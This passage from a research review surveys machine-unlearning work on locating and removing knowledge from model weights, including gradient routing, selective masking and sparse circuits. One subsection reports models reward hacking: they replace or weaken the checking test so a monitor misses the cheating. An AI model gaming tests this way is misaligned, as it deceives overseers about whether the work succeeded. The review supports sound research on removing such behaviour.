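The measure is less reliable after unlearning. Gradient ascent could reduce a model's correct answers to zero while leaving the geometry nearly unchanged, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. But across methods, the correlation between scatter and later recovery was only about 0.5 in magnitude, and its direction depended on how the researchers tried to recover the knowledge. More scatter went with less recovery when they put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery when they steered the activations. A single scatter score therefore can't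 rank unlearning methods by how much they removed. Peleg and colleagues also didn't try to recover the knowledge by retraining, so it is unknown whether their measure predicts the result of a relearning test.

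## Whether knowing the location makes removal more thorough

If a behavior depends on only a few parts of a model, and researchers can find them, editing just those parts should remove the behavior and leave the rest of the model alone. But the parts may also serve other behaviors, the search may return the wrong parts, or an edit elsewhere may work just as well. Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a model stores a fact doesn't predict where an edit will change its answer, but location might still matter for erasing the information.

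### Parts that serve several behaviors

In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found one circuit for the material to forget and another for an ability to keep, then used a logic solver to look for units whose removal would break only the first circuit. For WMDP's cybersecurity questions and a sentiment task, only 3.7% of the model's units qualified. Another 44.2% were "conflict" units, which the solver could neither remove nor keep without violating one of the two requirements.

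*CLUE* first trains the removable units to forget, then trains the conflict units to forget the target while keeping the ability. This changed 58% of the parameters, so the edit was not small. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 91% afterward, compared with 77% for WAGLE, an earlier method that also chooses which weights to train, and 63% when the same forgetting objective could change every weight. But average accuracy on seven unrelated tests fell from 62% to 39%, about the same as with WAGLE. Choosing the location helped preserve the ability included in the training but did little to preserve others.

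### Editing the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that researchers had been editing the wrong stage of factual recall. Methods such as causal tracing rank components by their effect on the output, which favors the components that extract an answer. Editing those components can leave the fact in the residual stream, where another prompt or a little retraining can recover it. Guo and colleagues instead edited the MLPs that add the fact to the stream.

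They used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. Probes could predict an athlete's sport much more accurately after layers 2 to 7 or 8, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage. They fine-tuned only these MLPs and compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or its faster approximation, attribution patching.

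The table shows the results of making the models forget which sport each basketball player plays. The training prompts were sentences to complete, so the multiple-choice questions test whether the forgetting carries over to another format.

| Weights trained | Still correct, sentence completion | Still correct, multiple choice | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
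| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The lookup edit did far better than either tracing method, but training the whole model came fairly close. A model could also pass this test by never answering "basketball", whoever the athlete is.

In a harder test, Guo and colleagues edited models to assign a false sport to each of 16 or 64 random athletes. Following Deeb and Roger, they then retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits placed by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. Guessing among three sports would give 33%, so the 20% is no sign of hidden knowledge, although the models may have kept repeating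 the false answers they had learned.

In an appendix, training the whole model, all MLPs, random MLPs or random components gave relearning results that the researchers call competitive with those from training the lookup stage. So although the experiment is good evidence that causal tracing identified a bad place to edit, it is weak evidence that editing the lookup stage works better than editing without targeting a location. On a broader set of facts, no more than 7% returned after any edit, so that test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

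Probes on the edited models support the explanation. After edits placed by the tracing methods, the true sport could still be recovered almost perfectly by probes on early layers. It was hardest to recover after edits to the lookup stage. However, the researchers had chosen the lookup layers using the same kind of probe, which gave those edits an advantage on this test.

### A known location that made no difference

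In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three existing ways of choosing which neurons to change. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied distillation.) They made Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B unlearn a tenth of TOFU's invented facts by changing only the output vectors of the chosen 10% of MLP neurons. Choosing the 10% at random balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods, in both models and on both summary scores. In follow-up tests with other settings, WAGLE slightly beat random selection on one of the scores but always did worse on the other.

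The search methods might have found the wrong neurons, so Lee and colleagues planted the facts themselves:

1. They trained a model on the 90% of facts to keep. This model served as the standard for perfect unlearning.
2. They picked a random 10% of MLP neurons and taught the model the remaining facts by changing only those neurons' output vectors.
3. They ran each unlearning method twice, once on the planted vectors and once on a different random 10%.

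They did this with four unlearning methods, two models and two scores, which makes 16 comparisons. The planted location scored better in nine and the random one in seven. None of the differences was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. One of the scores combines forgetting and retention, and higher is better. With NPO in Llama, for example, that score was 0.619 for the planted vectors and 0.625 for the random ones.

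An edit in the wrong place can produce the right output. Suppose neuron A stores a fact and has an activation of 2 and an output vector of (1, 0). Neuron B has an activation of 1 and an output vector of (0, 1).

| Edit | A adds | B adds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Set A's vector to zero | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Change B's vector to (−2, 1) | (2, 0) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |

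Both edits give the same total, but changing B leaves the fact in A. The fact would return if a prompt activated A without B, or if retraining restored B's old vector.

Something like this seems possible in real models. When Lee and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the never-taught model's MLP outputs at every layer, the random vectors did about as well as the planted ones. The main comparison scores only outputs, so distinguishing an erased fact from a canceled one would take a retraining test.

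### Personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined a planted location with retraining. They continued pretraining two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which exclude the embeddings, the normalization and the last two layers. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized the data well enough to use.

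The task was to forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three, so the target data was in 15% of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues tested email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers separately, with 100 people to forget each time. They compared three existing methods with an "oracle":

- AlphaEdit builds on ROME and edits MLP output matrices in five early layers.
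- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train.
- SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, can change any weight.
- The oracle uses ordinary gradient difference but changes only the weights assigned to the target groups.

Localization precision is the probability that a random target weight scores higher for change than a random weight outside the target, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers scored change in several ways, including its size and whether it reversed what the weight had learned, and kept each method's best result. The table shows the email test, and its middle columns give the share of tokens that the model still predicted correctly in the addresses it was meant to forget.

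| Method | Precision, 1B | Tokens still correct, 1B | Tokens still correct, 7B | MMLU change, 1B | MMLU change, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The other methods scored near chance on all four kinds of data and both models, with no existing method above 0.516. This is a finding, whereas the oracle's high precision follows from its design.

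For the retraining test, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose data it had memorized. They counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details it revealed at least once in 200 attempts. In the email test, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle the fewest.

For phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. This matters because numbers are harder to guess than email addresses. A model may be able to construct an address from a person's name, so some of the leaked addresses may be guesses rather than recovered memories. Testing a model that had never seen these people's data would show how many addresses can be guessed. In the 7B model, though, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 31 points when used to remove phone numbers and by 25 for license numbers, while the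 oracle changed it by less than a point. SimNPO may resist leaking partly because it damages the model, so for these fields the benefit of knowing the location may be less damage to the model's other abilities.

The oracle differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as its location, and it can change far fewer weights than SimNPO. Boglioni and colleagues report no run of gradient difference on an equally large random set of weights, so they can't say how much of the oracle's success comes from editing the right weights. Precision can't explain all the differences in leakage, because SimNPO leaked much less than MemFlex in the email test with nearly the same precision.

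### How the planted experiments fit together

Lee and colleagues compared the right location with a wrong one under the same objective, but their main comparison didn't include retraining. Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models but changed the objective along with the location. Both sets of results can hold if location matters little for stopping an output and more for making the removal last. This reading is reasonable, but its main support is the email results, and the competitive random baselines of Guo and colleagues count against it. Retraining the two kinds of model that Lee and colleagues produced would be a much better test.

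*LACUNA* gives better support for the claim that current methods rarely edit the right weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for knowledge that was not deliberately planted. In two open models, it locates vectors that each encode a concept and finds that existing unlearning methods barely change them. Directly ablating these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial attacks.

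Planted data may still be a poor guide to ordinary storage. A known set of weights holds everything about a planted person, whereas an ordinary fact may have copies in several layers and in attention heads. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. Planted data is harder to find in another respect, because *LACUNA* scattered each group's weights at random, so methods that choose whole modules could never match the target closely. But these methods were no more precise when the researchers looked only inside the modules they had edited.

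A large change to the right circuit doesn't guarantee lasting removal either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning had changed the circuit for hazardous knowledge in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The unlearning method RMU changed that circuit a lot and the surrounding domain's circuit little, as a targeted edit should. Yet brief retraining raised the RMU version's accuracy on the forgotten material by 27 percentage points. Across 11 versions, those whose target circuit had changed more tended to recover more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a version that unlearning barely changed had little to recover.

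### Weights instead of neurons

A search can also fail because the units it examines are too large. Suppose separate incoming weights make the same neuron fire for Python code and for French text. Deleting the neuron damages both abilities, but deleting only the weight that carries the Python signal leaves the French ability intact.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, compared ablating neurons with ablating single weights when they tried to remove Python coding from Pythia 14M, a very small model. They chose the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on ordinary text, and ranked the weights by the activation entering each weight times the activation leaving it. They call ablating weights "dramatically better", but they give no numbers for the comparison and tried it in only this one model.

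Neither kind of ablation worked as well as training the model to forget. MUDMAN, the study's own method, changes a weight only when the change would both weaken the unwanted ability and improve performance on retained text. About half of the weights meet this condition at any step, so the most successful method in this study does not rely on sparse updates.

Sondej and colleagues got their best results by training the weights that feed into the MLP's neurons. Facts are usually thought to be stored in the neurons' output vectors instead, and Lee and colleagues treat them that way. Sondej and colleagues suggest that only the input weights can switch a neuron off. Once it is off, training can't update the weights on either side of it, which makes relearning difficult. But the neuron's output vector might still hold the same information, in which case the edit would resist retraining by blocking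 access to the information without erasing it.

### Locations that move during training

Unlearning usually changes a model over many training steps, and the important parts may change during that time. Sondej and colleagues saw this when they located the unwanted circuit once, in the original model, and reused that location throughout. At first this worked about as well as their full method, which keeps training a copy of the model on the unwanted material to find what still needs changing. Later, the original location was too outdated to help.

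*Navigating by Old Maps*, by a team that includes the developers of *CLUE*, tested the question more directly. Chen and colleagues located 800 weight matrices important for arithmetic in Mistral 7B and trained only those, while trying to preserve performance on general science questions. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. The benefit seems to come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

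They repeated the comparison for unlearning with two targets, WMDP's biology questions and induction. The table also gives accuracy on the science questions that the model was supposed to keep answering.

| Weights trained | Biology accuracy | Science questions kept | Induction accuracy | Science questions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 31.5% | 46.7% | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Random | 28.4% | 44.1% | 4.8% | 35.9% |
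| Located | 26.4% | 45.7% | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Choosing the location deliberately rather than at random improved forgetting by 2 points for biology and 0.3 points for induction. This fits the researchers' view that location helps more with removing knowledge than with removing skills that depend on attention. The advantage is small even for biology, and these scores don't measure whether the removal would survive retraining.

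The circuits still changed when only the located weights could be updated. During biology unlearning, the measured change in the attention part of the circuit was 1.05, compared with 0.84 when all weights could change. Chen and colleagues suggest that freezing the other weights locks parts that would have become important and forces the model to reorganize around them.

To test this, they trained a model freely on arithmetic, located the circuit in the trained model, and then went back to the original model and trained only that circuit. This worked substantially better than training only the circuit found in the original model. However, the method requires training the model once just to find the circuit, and the arithmetic result doesn't establish that it would make unlearning more thorough.

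## Training models so that a behavior sits in removable parts

With the methods in the previous section, researchers have to find or guess where a trained model stores the material they want to remove. Developers who train the model themselves can instead choose the location before the model learns the material. *LACUNA* did this with personal data to grade methods that search for where material is stored. Other researchers do it so that they can delete the chosen parts afterwards.

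### Gradient routing

After each batch of text, training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. This is the weight's gradient, g, and training uses it to correct the weight:

new w = w − η × m × g

Here η is the step size and m is a mask, which is 1 for every weight in ordinary training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced gradient routing, which makes the mask depend on the text. For a given kind of text, developers can set m = 0 for most of the model, so that the text changes only the weights they chose for it.

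Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, whenever the next word was "California", the correction could pass through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that entry, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although only "California" had been routed there. Cloud and colleagues use the term absorption for related material ending up in the chosen place without being labeled.

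*Gradient Routing* added extra neurons to a 28-million-parameter model and trained it on children's stories. Training on selected words in stories about forests and trees mainly changed the extra neurons, which the researchers then deleted. To repair the damage, they trained the model a little more on the other stories. A reader's comment on the paper's LessWrong version points out that, before this additional training, deletion had greatly raised the loss on both kinds of story. This isn't surprising, because ordinary stories could use and change the extra neurons too, and nothing had taught the model to work without them. The researchers also ran the method on a 700-million-parameter model.

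### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this problem with selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the material to remove, here biology, and treat the training text in three ways:

| Text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that the text can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
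| Labeled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as something else | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabeled | On | All weights |

The rule for labeled biology text keeps biology knowledge out of all but the reserved weights. Forward masking sets the reserved weights to zero on other labeled text, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. Unlabeled text gets ordinary training. After training, the developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

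Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations. This altered what the remaining weights learned, and the text could still change the output vectors of unreserved neurons. Selective masking, a later method, calculates every gradient normally and then discards those for weights the text must not change.

In the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier had labeled the articles by topic. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

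After deletion, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It predicted text from neighboring sciences better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. Its loss on general topics was slightly higher than an ordinary model's, and the researchers report that matching the ordinary model would take 6% more computation, or 5% in their more detailed results.

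The researchers then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology text matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary model after RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, and relearning took two-thirds as many. Models that had seen little biology needed about as much text, which is good evidence that most of the information is gone from the weights and not just hidden.

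The masked model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues started from a less-trained version of the weakly filtered model, whose general loss matched the masked model's, the two relearning curves converged in their later parts. Masking therefore seems about as resistant to relearning as filtering. All of this evidence comes from prediction loss, because the models were too small to get useful scores on tests such as WMDP.

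### Why unlabeled examples drift to the reserved parts

The main argument for masking, rather than leaving the labeled biology text out of training, is that labels are never complete. If a filter misses an article, the whole model trains on it, whereas masking can still direct much of what the model learns from a missed article into the reserved weights.

Suppose training on labeled biology text has already made a reserved neuron respond to cell biology. On an unlabeled sentence about cells, its activation is 2, while an ordinary neuron's is 0.2. Training changes each neuron's output weight in proportion to its activation, and that change is multiplied by the activation again when the neuron produces its output. Each neuron's share of the correction is therefore proportional to its activation squared, which is 4 for the reserved neuron and 0.04 for the ordinary one. The reserved neuron accounts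 for 99% of the correction, so deleting it later removes most of what the model learned from the sentence.

But 100 ordinary neurons at 0.2 would together take half of the correction. Absorption is a tendency that depends on how specialized the reserved parts have become, so it has to be measured.

The model may also learn less from unlabeled text. If the reserved parts already predict a sentence well, little error remains, so training changes all the weights less. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, call this inoculation and distinguish it from absorption.

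Shilov and colleagues measured the combined effect with a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7%, whereas a filter that missed the same text would leak 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but that range is too narrow to support strong conclusions about large models.

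They also measured the gradients without any masking. Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more, relative to their size, than English text did. Both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, which fits less well with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Ward and colleagues didn't find as clear a separation in exploratory experiments, so there is less evidence for this explanation than for the low leakage itself.

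The method can also tolerate only some labeling errors. The missed Spanish text was in the unlabeled group, where the reserved weights are on. If text is wrongly labeled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero, so only the rest of the model learns from it. Developers should therefore label text as safe only when they are confident, and Shilov and colleagues labeled just 10% of the non-biology articles that way.

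### From 254 million to 5 billion parameters

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest pretraining test, using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers added a small removable MLP module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on different modules for different users instead of training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects.

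The paper measures a model's knowledge of a subject by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to reach the same loss. A score of 0.60 means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data scores well above zero, because general knowledge of language helps with every subject.

With complete labels, the modular models closely matched filtered ones at every size. A simpler method, which trains a model without the four subjects and then adds a LoRA adapter for each, also closely matched filtering. Routing had a clear advantage when the researchers labeled only half of the data. The 800-million-parameter routed model scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lack, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption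 but haven't tested this directly.

Their relearning test was much lighter than the one on Wikipedia. It used about half a million tokens per subject, whereas the 800-million-parameter model had originally trained on about 40 million. Larger models appeared to resist relearning better, but the researchers used the same number of relearning tokens even as the training data grew, which probably explains part of the trend. They also ran each of the two largest sizes only once. They don't know whether the separation survives later stages such as instruction tuning.

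### Moving knowledge that a model already has

All of these models learned the material with the masks already in place. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge within finished models, including Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 billion. (This is a different team from the Jin and colleagues who worked on backdoors.) These are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of each MLP layer into many small networks, the experts, and use a router to choose a few of them for each token. The method, called REX, has three steps:

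1. Add eight experts to every layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses most in comparison with ordinary text, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text can change only the new ones, and ordinary text can use and change only the old ones. Extra penalties train the router to send each kind to the right place.
3. Delete the new experts, then apply RMU to clean up what remains.

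The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last three rows show accuracy after 250 million tokens of instruction tuning on text without life-science material.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
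| RMU only, then tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU, then tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| As above, but with the new experts put back during tuning and deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deleting the new experts alone removed only 16% to 35% of the models' advantage over guessing. As a control, deleting the same number of random old experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score. The new experts do contain the knowledge, since putting them back into the cleaned-up Qwen model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. But the training seems to have copied the knowledge more than moved it, leaving much of it in the old parameters.

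The headline result is in the last row, which requires the developer to do the tuning with the new experts in place. People who download the public version don't have those experts, so the row above is closer to what they could do. In that row, the models recovered about half or more of the lost accuracy without training on any biology. That is still much better resistance than RMU alone provides, but worse than that of the small masked model, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

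### Routing a bad habit instead of a subject

Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. They froze a model's existing weights and added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor caught the model cheating, training on that attempt could change only the set to be deleted.

One task asked Qwen3 8B to solve a number puzzle in code and return the test that checks the answer. The monitor detected cheating only when the model replaced the test with one that always passes. When training penalized that trick, the model learned to remove one of the test's rules instead, and did so in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the designated neurons were deleted. Deleting the same neurons from a model trained without routing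 still left it cheating in about 22% of attempts.

They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on coding transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and a fifth of the cheating was labeled. After the removable part was deleted, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to, compared with about 30% for the model before this training. This was a single run. Because the original weights stay fixed, deletion can't remove any tendency to cheat that the model already had. The results also don't show how much further training it would take to bring the cheating back.

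### Weight-sparse transformers

Developers can also make the whole model simple enough for each behavior to use few parts, rather than assigning a subject to chosen parts. Gao and colleagues do this in their weight-sparse models by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over much of the residual stream.

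The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a fixed level when they mean-ablated everything else. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

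1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other neuron's signal from that position, which determines the closing mark.

The full circuit has 9 connections and 12 nodes, which are neurons or single channels that components read and write. Mean-ablating everything outside a task's circuit preserved performance, while ablating the circuit's own nodes severely damaged it. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary on these tasks.

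Even here, the two neurons and two attention channels aren't used only for closing strings. They have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Cutting those 9 would therefore be a more precise edit than deleting the neurons. Gao and colleagues also report that concepts in harder tasks are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights have a single describable use. They zeroed a weight, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rule held reliably for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in a sparse model by Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is a large improvement,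 but we still wouldn't know everything a typical weight in a sparse model does before deleting it.

Gao and colleagues showed that training can produce small circuits, but not that deleting one removes a behavior permanently. Showing that would require retraining the model after the deletion and checking whether the behavior returns. A small circuit might even be easy to relearn, since training would have only a few connections to rebuild.

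A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Condensing a circuit after training

Another option, which takes less compute, is to train an ordinary model to use a smaller circuit for one behavior. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this in rounds. Each round ranks the connections between heads, MLP layers and the output, and cuts up to 30% of those that remain, weakest first. It then trains a LoRA adapter until the reduced model reproduces the original's predictions. If accuracy on the task falls by more than 5 points, or the model becomes more than 5% worse at ordinary text, the method undoes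 the round and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four language tasks in eight models, from GPT-2 small to models with 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than one found by a standard search of the unchanged model, by a factor of about eight on average. Running the same procedure without changing the weights gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the gain comes from the training.

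To test necessity, he cut the whole condensed circuit and left every other connection open. The table gives median accuracy across runs.

| Task | Intact | Circuit cut | Same number of random connections cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Repeating earlier text | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Completing code documentation | 100% | 0% | 97% |

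Cutting the circuit therefore stops the behavior on these prompts, and the rest of the model doesn't make up for the loss. On the IOI task, 52% is about what guessing would give. The zeros are harder to interpret because each cut connection carries a signal from a similar prompt with a different right answer. The model may still have the ability but be answering that other prompt.

The test also doesn't show that the old mechanism is gone. Anyone who can remove the LoRA adapter can restore the original model and its larger circuit. In GPT-2 small, the condensed IOI circuit has 24 heads and leaves out three of the eight known backup name movers. Those three are still in the model. They didn't restore performance on the task when the circuit was cut, but retraining might strengthen them. A relearning test could check this by comparing a model whose circuit was condensed and then cut with an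 ordinary model whose larger circuit was cut.
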